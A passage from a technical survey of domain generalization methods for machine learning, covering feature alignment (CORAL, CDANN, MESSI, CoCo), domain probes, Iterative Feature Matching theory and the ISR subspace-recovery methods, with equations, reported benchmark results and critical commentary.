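$$T \le \frac{\delta}{2}\,\max_{i\ne j}\|H_i(\theta^*) - H_j(\theta^*)\|_F + o(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is larger when "near-optimal" allows more loss. When no such classifier exists, differences between gradients enter the bound too.

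The bound assumes that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues defend this by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution, but sketches are not a mixture of photos, art and cartoons. The assumption also removes most of the difficulty, because a classifier's error on a mixture is a weighted average of its errors on the components and so can't exceed its error on the worst training domain.

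The link between moments and gradients is still useful because it shows what covariances miss. In the earlier example with a stable feature $x_1$ and an unstable feature $x_2$, suppose $x_2$ has mean $2y$ in one training domain and $-2y$ in the other. Each feature has the same mean and variance in both domains, but their covariance is +2 in one and −2 in the other. CORAL detects this difference, but dropping either feature would remove it, so the loss does not identify $x_2$ as the unstable one. The gradient does identify it, because for a logistic classifier with all weights at zero, the gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1,2)$ in one domain and $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1,-2)$ in the other, which differ only in the entry for $x_2$.

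Results on Colored MNIST, where colour is the unstable feature, fit this account. With hyperparameters chosen on test-domain data, ERM scored 54.5% and CORAL 55.7%. The method Chen and colleagues propose, which matches gradients and Hessians, scored 62.5%, and Fishr, which matches the variances of gradients, scored 62.0%. The gap was much smaller on PACS, where ERM and CORAL both scored 80.2% and Chen and colleagues' method scored 81.6%.

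### When class proportions differ

Aligning whole distributions can destroy label information if some classes are more common in one domain than in another. Suppose class A makes up 80% of one domain and 20% of another, and the two representations have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier on top must then predict A equally often in both domains. Call that share $q$. The classifier gets at least $|0.8 - q|$ of the images wrong in the first domain and at least $|q - 0.2|$ wrong in the second, so

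$$\text{error}_1 + \text{error}_2 \;\ge\; |0.8 - q| + |q - 0.2| \;\ge\; 0.6.$$

At best, the average error is 30%, even if a child could tell the classes apart.

Matching only the means also penalises robust features when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose a feature is perfectly robust, with mean $a$ for class A and mean $b$ for the other class in both domains. Its overall mean is $0.8a + 0.2b$ in one domain and $0.2a + 0.8b$ in the other, a difference of $0.6(a-b)$. The loss is zero only when $a = b$, and then the feature's mean no longer separates the classes.

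Class-conditional alignment avoids this by comparing images of class A only with other images of class A, and likewise for every other class. CDANN, the class-conditional variant of DANN, gives the domain classifier access to the label. With a separate domain classifier $g_c$ for each class $c$ in the set of classes $\mathcal{Y}$, the adversarial term becomes

$$-\frac{\lambda}{N\,|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[\ell(g_c(z),i)\,\big|\,y=c\big].$$

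A classifier that gets 95% of each class right can now predict A for 77% of images in one domain and 23% in the other, with an error of 5% in both.

CDANN's advantage over DANN does not always appear in practice. Terra Incognita has a serious imbalance of this kind, so CDANN should do better there. But *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) lists 46.7% for DANN, 45.8% for CDANN and 46.1% for ERM. Differences this small may be noise, but they don't show the expected gain.

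Class-conditional alignment also has gaps of its own:

- It leaves alone any feature that behaves the same way in every training domain, like coat colour in the earlier example of black cats and white dogs.
- It still penalises habitat, because photographs of a species that lives in both savanna and forest differ by camera even within the class.
- It needs examples of the same class from at least two domains in each batch. On DomainNet, a benchmark with many classes, most classes are missing from any one batch.
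- It does not fix the final decision rule. When class A goes from 80% to 20% of the data, the odds of A given the same $z$ fall by a factor of 16, so one classifier cannot be optimal in both domains unless the classes are perfectly separable.

### Measuring what a step removed

A *domain probe* is a new classifier trained to predict the domain from the frozen representation, which shows how much domain information remains after alignment. If its accuracy is no better than chance, it has detected no domain information. A new probe is more reliable than DANN's own domain classifier, which may score poorly only because $\phi$ was trained against it.

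Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, use three probes to test whether a classifier can tell apart the training domains, the training and unseen domains together, and the training and unseen domains within each class. They subtract the accuracy expected by chance from each probe's accuracy, so a score of zero means that the classifier did no better than chance.

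However, a probe can miss information. In the example with correlations of +0.5 and −0.5, a logistic regression would learn weights of zero and score 50%, because the two domains have equal means. If the features are normally distributed, a probe that uses the sign of their product would score 66.7%. Galstyan and colleagues give the probe the same form as the label classifier because information that the label classifier cannot use should not affect its predictions.

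*Class-conditional discrepancy* measures the average distance between domains within each class. It needs no extra classifier, but it depends on the scale of the representation. For example, halving every entry of $z$ divides the CORAL loss by 16 without removing any information.

Neither measure shows whether a step improved accuracy. To find out, Galstyan and colleagues compare four errors, and the increase from each to the next isolates one kind of failure. The last column shows these errors for the earlier two-feature example, where $x_2$ has mean $2y$ in the single training domain and $-2y$ in the single unseen domain.

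| Error measured | What an increase over the previous row indicates | Two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, on training domains | (Starting point) The model underfits the training data | 1.3% |
| Best classifier for the unseen domains, on unseen domains | The representation lacks information about unseen domains | 1.3% |
| Best single classifier for all domains, on unseen domains | The information is there, but arranged differently in each domain | 15.9% |
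| Trained classifier, on unseen domains | Training chose the wrong classifier | 91.0% |

Most of the error in the example, 75.1 points, comes from the final classifier. Alignment can reduce that part by changing the features, but so can a better choice of weights.

Galstyan and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no errors on the training domains will make none on unseen domains if each class has the same distribution of representations in every domain, including the unseen ones. However, training can enforce this alignment only across the training domains.

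In their experiments on a version of Colored MNIST where each domain has its own colour for each digit, every algorithm, even ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable. The unseen domains usually remained easy to distinguish, and error on them was mostly above 80%. The representations still separated the digits within each domain, so the errors came from how the domains lined up and from the final classifier.

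One exception to this pattern is a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the domain, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. At a penalty strength of 0.1, its error stayed above 70%. At a strength near 1, it removed the domain differences everywhere and reached an error of 9% on both training and unseen domains. Stronger penalties made the representation collapse and raised the error on the training domains as well.

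The result was different on Camelyon17, where alignment carried over to the unseen hospital but invariance did not correlate with accuracy. The largest source of error among the better models was missing information about the unseen domain. As training made the domains harder to distinguish, this error became large and erratic, even under ERM.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose features still clearly distinguished the hospitals, and trained only a classifier on top. Test error was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so domain information alone may not explain the gap. But the result shows that a model can generalise well to a new hospital even if its features reveal which hospital a slide came from.

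### What happens as alignment gets stronger

To measure the effect of $\lambda$, Nguyen and colleagues trained on one split of PACS with a class-conditional alignment loss at six strengths. They recorded the discrepancy, the accuracy of a class-conditional domain probe and the accuracy on the unseen domain. With three training domains, a probe that guesses would score about 33%.

| Alignment strength $\lambda$ | Class-conditional discrepancy | Domain probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen domain |
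|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

As alignment strength increases, the domain information falls steadily, but accuracy on the unseen domain peaks at a strength of 0.01 and then drops sharply. At a strength of 10, both the probe and the classifier perform close to chance, which for the classifier is one in seven on PACS.

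At the best setting, the probe still identifies the domain of about nine images in ten, so the gain came from a small change to the representation rather than from removing nearly all domain information. The smallest non-zero strength more than halved the discrepancy while barely changing the probe's accuracy. The discrepancy may have fallen partly because the representation shrank.

These results come from a single split, and the peak is only 2.5 points above no alignment. Three of the six settings have exactly the same mean accuracy, 89.24%, which is an odd coincidence. Neither concern can explain a collapse this large. The collapse happened under class-conditional alignment, so unequal class proportions are unlikely to be the cause.

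Nguyen and colleagues argue that adding domains makes the problem worse. They consider an ideal objective,

$$I(z;y) - \lambda\sum_{i<j} I\big(z;D \mid y,\,D\in\{i,j\}\big),$$

which rewards information about the label and penalises domain information for each pair of domains within each class. Each new domain adds penalties that can't be negative, so the best achievable value can only fall or stay the same. If the penalties reach exactly zero, the label information in the representation also can't increase. The proof treats $I(z;y)$ as unchanged when new domains join the data. It also counts all label information as equal, although losing the part that comes from non-robust features is the purpose of alignment.

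They tested the prediction on handwritten digits that varied in rotation and in how well colour matched the label. They increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while holding the total amount of data fixed. With CORAL at its weakest setting, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with 17 domains. At 500 times that strength, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. Without an ERM baseline, we can't tell how much of the decline comes from having fewer images per domain, but the larger drop under stronger alignment supports the theory.

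Their remedy, MESSI, aligns some domains more strongly than others. It replaces the single representation with six small networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes to each image. Let $\rho_{i,c}^{(m)}$ be the average weight that the router gives expert $m$ on images of class $c$ from domain $i$. The loss aligns class $c$ between domains $i$ and $j$ within that expert with strength

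$$a_{ijc}^{(m)} = \sigma\big(\alpha\rho_{i,c}^{(m)}\big)\,\sigma\big(\alpha\rho_{j,c}^{(m)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha = 4$. Further losses push the router towards clear choices, spread the work across experts and keep the experts different from one another. An expert can then keep a feature that is stable in only some of the domains.

The choice is fairly soft. Even when the router sends an expert no images of a class, the strength is 0.25, against a maximum of about 0.96. Still, it made a difference on PACS in a comparison of models with the same architecture:

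| What the experts align | PACS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% |
| Every class across every pair of domains | 87.1% |
| A random selection | 87.0% |
| A selection by the router, without the losses for clear and balanced routing | 89.0% |
| A selection by the router, with all losses (MESSI) | 90.9% |

Uniform alignment lowered the score by 2 points, and selective alignment raised it by 1.8, but only with the extra routing losses. The random control is weak evidence about sparse alignment, because its strongest alignments overlapped almost completely with those of the uniform version. With a ResNet-50 backbone, MESSI took 12.4 times as long to train as ERM. A faster version using MMD to measure distance took 4.2 times as long as ERM and scored 89.3%, almost the same as no alignment.

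### Alignment makes features less varied

Alignment can also reduce the variety of features within a class. Liu and colleagues studied contrastive methods, which pull together the representations of images from the same class and, in most versions, push those of different classes apart. These methods compare representations entry by entry, but different entries often respond to the same thing. In a network trained on PACS, for example, units 677 and 136 both detect dogs' noses.

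Suppose one dog activates only the first of these units, giving (1, 0), and another activates only the second, giving (0, 1). The squared distance between them is 2, so an alignment loss pushes the network to respond to both dogs the same way. The network then loses one of its two ways of finding a nose, possibly the one that worked on sketches.

To measure variety, Liu and colleagues scaled the representations to unit length and summed $\log(1/\|z_i - z_j\|)$ over all pairs. This sum is high when the points crowd together. Two contrastive methods, SelfReg and CondCAD, left each class crowded into a narrow region.

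Their remedy, CoCo, groups units that respond to the same images and aligns the weighted total for each group. With equal weights, the two dogs would get the same total, so the loss would not penalise the difference between them. The features became more varied, and accuracy on PACS rose from 85.6% to 86.9% for SelfReg and from 85.0% to 86.4% for CondCAD. When the grouping ignored both class and domain labels, SelfReg reached only 85.8%, so most of its gain depended on finding the right groups.

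Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on CORAL, MMD or DANN. These losses compare distributions rather than individual images, so the two dogs would cause no penalty if each domain contained both kinds in the same proportion. But the same problem can arise if one unit fires mostly on photos and the other mostly on sketches.

### Reasons to work in steps

A single alignment loss controls the removal of many features with one number, $\lambda$. In the PACS experiment, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while the probe still identified the domain of 80% of images. The network had begun to lose useful information before it lost most of the domain information. Iterative Feature Matching removes a few dimensions, retrains and measures again, so it could stop before useful information is lost.

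A difference between two domains may come from image style, class proportions or a reversed correlation, and each needs a different response. Separating label information from domain information before aligning anything would give the alignment step a better target. Keeping a copy of the original representation would also help, because no later classifier can use a feature that $\phi$ has already discarded. In the MESSI comparison, uniform alignment lowered accuracy and selective alignment raised it, so a method may do better if it chooses which domains to match and when.

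A single step with a small $\lambda$ beat no alignment by 2.5 points in the PACS experiment, and it takes much less compute than a series of steps. A staged method therefore has to beat both ERM and a well-tuned single step, with both baselines tuned without access to the unseen domain.

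## Removing non-robust dimensions round by round

A representation can contain hundreds of non-robust dimensions, and a few training domains may not be enough to expose them all. Iterative Feature Matching removes them in rounds. Each round finds the largest part of the representation that looks the same, within each class, across a small group of domains, and discards the rest. The next round uses new domains. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed the method in *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), mainly to explain why alignment methods such as CORAL can work and to find out how few domains such a method needs.

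### The data model

The theory rests on a linear model that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who later proposed DARE, introduced in 2021 to study invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Behind each input lie $r$ robust features, $u$, and $d_s$ non-robust features, $v$, where $d_s$ may be much larger than $r$. In domain $i$,

$$u \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\,\Sigma), \qquad v \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\nu_i,\,\Lambda_i), \qquad x = S\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\end{pmatrix}.$$

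The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the robust features are the same in every domain, while $\nu_i$ and $\Lambda_i$ change. The matrix $S$ mixes the features, so each of the $d = r + d_s$ numbers the learner sees may be partly robust and partly non-robust.

In the original model, $\Lambda_i$ was a multiple of the identity matrix, so all the non-robust features in a domain had the same variance. Chen and colleagues allow almost any covariance:

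$$\Lambda_i = \bar\Lambda_i + G_iG_i^\top.$$

An adversary may choose any $\bar\Lambda_i$ within a size limit, but the entries of $G_i$ are independent standard normal noise. This noise rules out contrived cases in which the non-robust covariances match across domains.

The theory also assumes unlimited data from each domain, so only the number of domains is limited. The test domains are copies of the training domains with $\nu_i$ flipped to $-\nu_i$, the same reversal as in the earlier two-feature example.

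### The procedure

The method needs to know $r$, the number of robust dimensions, in advance. It then works as follows:

1. Start with all $d$ dimensions of $x$.
2. Draw a random group of training domains that no earlier round has used.
3. Find the largest number of dimensions $r_t$ for which some matrix $U_t$ with orthonormal rows satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[U_t\cdots U_1\,xx^\top\,U_1^\top\cdots U_t^\top \,\big|\, y\big] = C_t \quad \text{for every domain } i \text{ in the group.}$$
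4. Keep only these $r_t$ dimensions, and repeat from step 2 until $r$ dimensions remain.
5. Train a linear classifier by ERM on the projected data from all the training domains.

$C_t$ can be any matrix that is the same for every domain in the group. Requiring the projection to have orthonormal rows rules out the trivial solution of shrinking everything to zero. Looking for the largest projection keeps the robust dimensions, because if a matching projection left one out, adding it back would give a larger projection whose moments still match.

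Chen and colleagues find $r_t$ by binary search, which works because removing a row from a matching projection leaves a smaller projection that also matches. To test each candidate size, they run gradient descent on the squared differences between the projected covariances, with a penalty for rows that are not orthonormal. They accept the size if the total gets close enough to zero. If a run fails, a matching projection of that size may still exist, because gradient descent can miss it.

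The condition in step 3 uses second moments, which include the class means. The proof, the gradient-descent version and the example below use covariances instead.

The method trains a classifier only at the end, so it does not use accuracy to decide which dimensions to remove or when to stop.

### A small case

This example has one robust dimension with variance 1 and two non-robust dimensions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that are uncorrelated within each class. We ignore the means. The last column of the table gives the variance along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ equally.

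| Domain | Variance of robust dimension | Variance of $v_1$ | Variance of $v_2$ | Variance along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

The first round uses domains 1 and 2. The robust dimension matches across them, but $v_1$ and $v_2$ do not. The directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ each have variance 2.5 in both domains, so the method can keep either one. It can't keep both, because their covariance is $-1.5$ in domain 1 and $+1.5$ in domain 2. The largest matching projection therefore has two dimensions, the robust one and one of these two directions.

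Suppose the method keeps $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The second round uses domains 3 and 4, where this direction has variances of 2.5 and 2.0, so it no longer matches across domains. Any mixture of it with the robust dimension also fails to match. Only the robust dimension is left, and the method stops. The other direction would have failed the same test.

### Why the number of domains grows slowly

From domain 1 to domain 2, the variance of $v_1$ rises by 3 and that of $v_2$ falls by 3. The surviving direction has the same variance in both domains only because the rise and the fall cancel. Similarly, in higher dimensions, the change in the covariance matrix between two domains has some positive and some negative eigenvalues. Each non-robust dimension that survives has to balance a positive eigenvalue against a negative one, so at most half of the non-robust dimensions can survive a round.

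With groups of two and exact covariances, the number of non-robust dimensions would fall from 32 to at most 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and then 0. That takes at most six rounds and 12 domains. Doubling $d_s$ adds one round, so 1,000 non-robust dimensions would need at most 20 domains.

Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for larger groups. With probability at least $1 - \exp(-\Omega(d_s))$, the method finishes in $O(\log d_s)$ rounds and returns the best classifier that uses only the robust features. The proof has three steps:

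- **One round.** Take any fixed projection onto $k$ non-robust dimensions. The random parts of the covariances make it very unlikely to match across many domains. The proof covers the space of all projections with a finite grid, adds up the probabilities over the grid, and concludes that no such projection matches across roughly $d_s/k$ domains, ignoring logarithmic factors.
- **Repetition.** The next group of domains is independent of the projection that the method has already chosen, so the same argument applies to the dimensions that remain. Each round at least roughly halves the number of non-robust dimensions.
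- **The last round.** Three domains are enough to remove the last one or two non-robust dimensions.

The stated bound of $O(\log d_s)$ domains treats the size of each group as constant. The lemma behind the theorem uses groups whose size grows with $\log d_s$, so it supports a total closer to $(\log d_s)^2$. Counting eigenvalues for groups of two avoids the extra factor but gives no margin for error in the covariances.

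Fresh domains matter because, with only a few domains, some non-robust directions will match across all of them by coincidence, and a search over all the domains together can find those directions. Chen and colleagues describe this as domains "colluding" to produce a misleading solution. If the method fixes a projection before it looks at the next group of domains, it can't tailor the projection to that group. By a rough count of equations and unknowns, a method that matches all the domains at once would need more than $d/r$ of them.

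### How ERM and invariant risk minimisation fail

The same linear model can mislead ERM and IRM when there are $d_s$ or fewer training domains.

For ERM, let $\sigma$ be a lower bound on the standard deviation of the features in every direction. Suppose a linear classifier reaches an accuracy of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\|\mu\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

in every training domain. Chen and colleagues prove that it then gets at least half of the examples wrong in every reversed domain. Robust features alone can't raise accuracy above $\Phi(\|\mu\|/\sigma)$. To reach the higher threshold, the classifier must draw at least as much of its signal from the non-robust features as from the robust ones. When the non-robust features reverse, they cancel or outweigh the rest.

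In the earlier two-feature example, $\|\mu\|$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, so the threshold is 97.7%. The combined rule scored 98.7% in training and 9.0% after the reversal, as the theorem predicts. If instead 10 of 1,000 dimensions are robust, and they hold a proportionate share of a mean vector of length 1, then $\|\mu\|$ is about 0.1. With $\sigma = 1$, the threshold drops to 57.9%.

The theorem specifies at most $d_s$ domains, but the argument above works for any number. The number of domains does affect whether such a classifier exists. If there are at most $d_s$ domains and the vectors $\nu_i$ are linearly independent, some set of weights agrees with all of them. With more domains, the vectors can conflict, so there may be no such weights.

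IRM is supposed to avoid this by using only features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. But a non-robust feature can pass that test too. In the small case above, let the means of $(v_1, v_2)$ be $(1,2)$ times $y$ in domain 1 and $(2,1)$ times $y$ in domain 2. Now consider the feature

$$s = 0.6\,(v_1 + v_2).$$

The variable $s$ has mean $1.8y$ and variance 1.8 in both domains, so the best classifier based on $s$ is the same in both. If the robust feature has mean $y$ and variance 1, a classifier using it alone is 84.1% accurate, and adding $s$ raises accuracy to 95.3%. IRM therefore does better in training by including $s$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ reverse in the unseen domain, accuracy falls to 31.6%.

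Chen and colleagues prove that a feature like $s$ always exists when there are at most $d_s$ domains with linearly independent means. Each domain restricts the feature's weights to an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. With $d_s$ domains, these ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points. The origin, where every weight is zero, is one of them, so there must be at least one more.

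Iterative Feature Matching can also fail with so few domains. The feature $s$ lies along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that remains after the first round of the small case and is removed only when domains 3 and 4 are added. With two non-robust dimensions, the method may need four domains, while the bound for IRM in the original model is three ($d_s + 1$). Its logarithmic growth in the number of domains is an advantage only when $d_s$ is larger. At $d_s = 32$, the method's figure is 12 domains and IRM's is 33.

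Both theorems show that a bad solution can satisfy the training objective, not that training will always find one. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" with so few domains, but accordingly softened this to "can fail" in the 2022 conference version.

### Experiments

The first experiment follows the data model closely, with 3 robust dimensions, 32 non-robust dimensions and 1,000 samples per domain. The robust features have mean $y$ and variance 1, so a classifier using only these could reach 95.8% accuracy. The non-robust means are random and usually much larger. Chen and colleagues varied the number of training domains from 3 to 15, always well below $d_s$.

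With the same number of domains, Iterative Feature Matching had the highest test accuracy. CORAL came next, and both needed far fewer domains than ERM or IRM. This supports the theory's main claim, including when data is limited.

The experiment doesn't show that each round needs fresh domains, because a version that reused all the domains in every round did about as well. By a rough count, matching everything at once needs 12 domains here ($d/r = 35/3$), the same number as rounds with groups of two, so the experiment was unlikely to distinguish the two approaches.

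In the second experiment, Noised MNIST, Chen and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into 12 domains and added a row of 28 noisy pixels to each image. In training, the average of the noise depends on the digit, so the noise predicts the label. Its covariance differs between domains. In the test domains, the noise depends on a randomly chosen digit instead, so it doesn't predict the label.

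The original form of Iterative Feature Matching fails on MNIST because its moment-matching stage does not account for whether features distinguish the digits, and it does not extract features that do. In the linear model, the largest matching projection is guaranteed to keep the robust dimensions, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier and the matching together. They compared CORAL on the last layer alone with CORAL on every layer, using either all the domains at each layer or a separate group of domains for each layer. The table gives test accuracy for a one-layer network and two three-layer networks.

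| Method | One layer, width 24 | Widths 128, 50, 24 | Widths 24, 24, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, every layer, separate domains | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| CORAL, every layer, all domains | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

In the network whose layers shrink, matching every layer with all the domains raised accuracy by 12.7 points over matching only the last layer. In the network with constant width, the gain was 3.2 points, and accuracy was barely higher than in the one-layer network. Chen and colleagues conclude that shrinking the layers is crucial. This fits the theory, in which each round must remove dimensions to make progress.

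However, the shrinking network also has wider early layers. A network with widths of 128, 128 and 128 would show whether the gain comes from shrinking or from the extra width. ERM did worse in the wider network, but extra width could still help a method that matches every layer.

In the shrinking network, matching separate groups of domains scored 2.4 points lower than matching all of them. Separate groups require less computation, but the experiment provides no evidence that they prevent misleading solutions in neural networks.

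The accuracy figures are also likely to be too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate and penalty strengths by test accuracy. This favours methods with more settings to tune, and CORAL has a penalty strength as well as the learning rate, which is ERM's only setting. The 12.7-point gain is less open to this objection, since it is measured between versions of CORAL.

### What the method needs

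Iterative Feature Matching relies on several conditions that real data may not meet.

**The method needs enough data to estimate covariances accurately.** With finite data, even a robust dimension never matches exactly across domains, so the method needs a tolerance. In the small case, the second round has to distinguish a variance of 2.5 from one of 2.0. With 1,000 examples of a class per domain, this difference of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard errors. With 32 examples, it is only 0.6 standard errors, and the method could easily keep the non-robust direction. A tighter tolerance would start to remove robust dimensions instead.

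If $r$, the assumed number of robust dimensions, is too high, the method can stop while non-robust dimensions remain. If $r$ is too low, the loop never reaches its target because the true robust dimensions keep matching. Stopping when a new group removes nothing would be one way to avoid choosing $r$, but it would also depend on the tolerance.

The method needs fresh domains in each round, and the three training domains in PACS are enough for only one round. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks have just four to six domains in total, and use this as an argument against methods whose requirements grow linearly with $d_s$. This shortage is also a problem for the round-by-round method, which is better suited to datasets with many domains, such as iWildCam.

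The proof assumes that the input is a linear mixture of features, and that robust features have the same distribution within each class in every domain. The method would therefore remove useful features that vary across domains, such as habitat, and working in rounds does not fix this.

### Removing everything in one step

Under the same data model, it is possible to remove all the non-robust dimensions at once with only two domains. In the small case, subtracting the covariance matrix of domain 1 from that of domain 2 gives

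$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&4&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the robust dimension has an eigenvalue of zero, so we can keep it and discard the rest. Iterative Feature Matching needed four domains because it only checks whether the variances and covariances of the dimensions it keeps match across domains. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ passed this check because its own variance did not change. But its covariance with the discarded direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, changed from $-1.5$ to $+1.5$, and the subtraction detects this.

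Chen and colleagues describe such an algorithm themselves and prove that it works. They call it "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on the data model, and say they aimed to explain alignment methods rather than to solve this particular model. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the theorem a weaker argument for working in rounds, because a single step succeeds with fewer domains in the setting the proof covers.

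Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, developed the one-step approach independently. They use the original data model, and their method, Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery (ISR), has two versions:

- **ISR-Mean** computes the average input for one class in each domain. These averages differ only along non-robust directions, so the method keeps the $r$ directions in which they vary least. It needs $d_s + 1$ domains, since fewer averages cannot vary in all $d_s$ directions.
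- **ISR-Cov** subtracts the class covariance matrices of two domains and keeps the $r$ directions with eigenvalues closest to zero. Two domains are enough if their non-robust variances differ.

Both versions of ISR then train a linear classifier on the dimensions they keep. Standard eigenvector algorithms reliably find the best solution, so ISR avoids a problem with gradient descent, where it can be unclear whether a run failed because of the objective or the optimisation. Like Iterative Feature Matching, ISR requires the number of robust dimensions as an input.

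ISR-Cov also has trouble with limited data when two domains have similar non-robust variances, because sampling noise can hide the difference between zero and non-zero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for many pairs of domains and take a kind of average of the resulting subspaces. Each calculation starts from the full set of dimensions, so this version uses more domains but doesn't remove dimensions round by round.

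The ISR experiments used synthetic data with 5 robust and 5 non-robust dimensions, and 10,000 samples from each of 2 to 10 domains. ISR-Mean reliably matched the best possible robust classifier when trained on more than five domains. ISR-Cov matched it with only two domains on the datasets where the variances differed. Both results agree with the theory. The comparison included ERM and IRM but not Iterative Feature Matching.

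Wang and colleagues then applied ISR to the frozen features of trained networks and replaced only the final classifier. They used Waterbirds and two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is the person's gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained with ERM.

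| Dataset | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

These are large gains for a method that leaves the network unchanged, although ISR-Cov also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%. The gains were much smaller for networks trained with GroupDRO, which already focuses on the worst group. On Waterbirds, for example, ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy from 90.8% to 91.0%, while ISR-Mean lowered it slightly.

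Like the earlier Waterbirds results, however, these results provide little evidence about performance on unseen domains. Wang and colleagues treated each value of the spurious attribute as a domain, so each dataset has only two domains, and both appear in training. With two domains, the guarantee for ISR-Mean also covers only one non-robust dimension, and the features of a deep network surely contain more.

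Which version of ISR works better also depends on the backbone. On Waterbirds with frozen CLIP features, an ordinary linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised it to 71.8%, but ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%, whereas ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on networks trained with ERM. Differences in covariance are therefore not always the better guide to which dimensions to remove.

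Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extended the approach to regression and to tasks with more than two classes. With $k$ classes, each domain provides $k$ class averages, so the number of domains required falls to

$$\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1.$$

With 32 non-robust dimensions, ten classes require 5 domains instead of 33, and two classes require 17. The original model requires 33 because its two class averages are at opposite points, so the second average adds no information. Regression still requires $d_s + 1$ domains.

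The method can use fewer than $d_s + 1$ domains only if the averages of different classes move in different directions from one domain to the next. If a change of camera shifts every class average by the same vector, ten classes reveal no more non-robust directions than one, and the method again needs $d_s + 1$ domains.

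## Training in phases to separate label information from domain information

Iterative Feature Matching and ISR discard directions from a linear space. A deep network can also learn to separate label information from domain information in phases, with each phase using something the previous one produced. IRSS aligns image styles, then searches the aligned features for spurious objects. The direct-effect method trains one network to recognise the domain, then uses that network to rebalance the data for a second one. Compositional Feature Alignment assigns class and domain to perpendicular directions before fine-tuning.

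Papers on these methods call features causal and spurious, or direct and indirect. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the words "robust" and "non-robust" instead. It first separates out domain-specific features, then divides the rest into robust and non-robust ones. But its domains are natural images and images under different adversarial attacks, so the features it keeps are robust to adversarial perturbations.

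### Removing style, then spurious objects

Li, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Representation Learning via Decoupling Style and Spurious Features*, point out that images in PACS differ in two ways. A cartoon elephant and a photographed elephant differ in style, but two cartoon elephants can also have different objects around them. Their method, IRSS, uses adversarial training against style and an IRM penalty against the surrounding objects. It needs images and class labels but no domain labels, so it has to create its own groups:

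1. For each image, compute the mean and variance of the feature maps at several layers of the network. Research on style transfer uses such statistics to describe style. Sort the images into style clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Train a discriminator to predict the style cluster from $\phi(x)$, and train $\phi$ to make it fail, as in DANN.
3. Cluster the representations $\phi(x)$ in each batch into "environments", which should group images with similar spurious objects.
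4. Add a penalty $Q_e$ for each environment $e$. The simpler version multiplies the classifier's output by a number $s$ and penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to $s$ at $s = 1$. The penalty is zero when a small rescaling would not improve the classifier in that environment.

The whole objective is

$$\sum_{e}\big[\hat R_e(w\circ\phi) + \lambda_1 Q_e\big] - \lambda_2 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ent}},$$

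where $L_{\text{style}}$ is the discriminator's loss and $L_{\text{ent}}$ encourages confident predictions. After training, IRSS keeps only $\phi$ and $w$.

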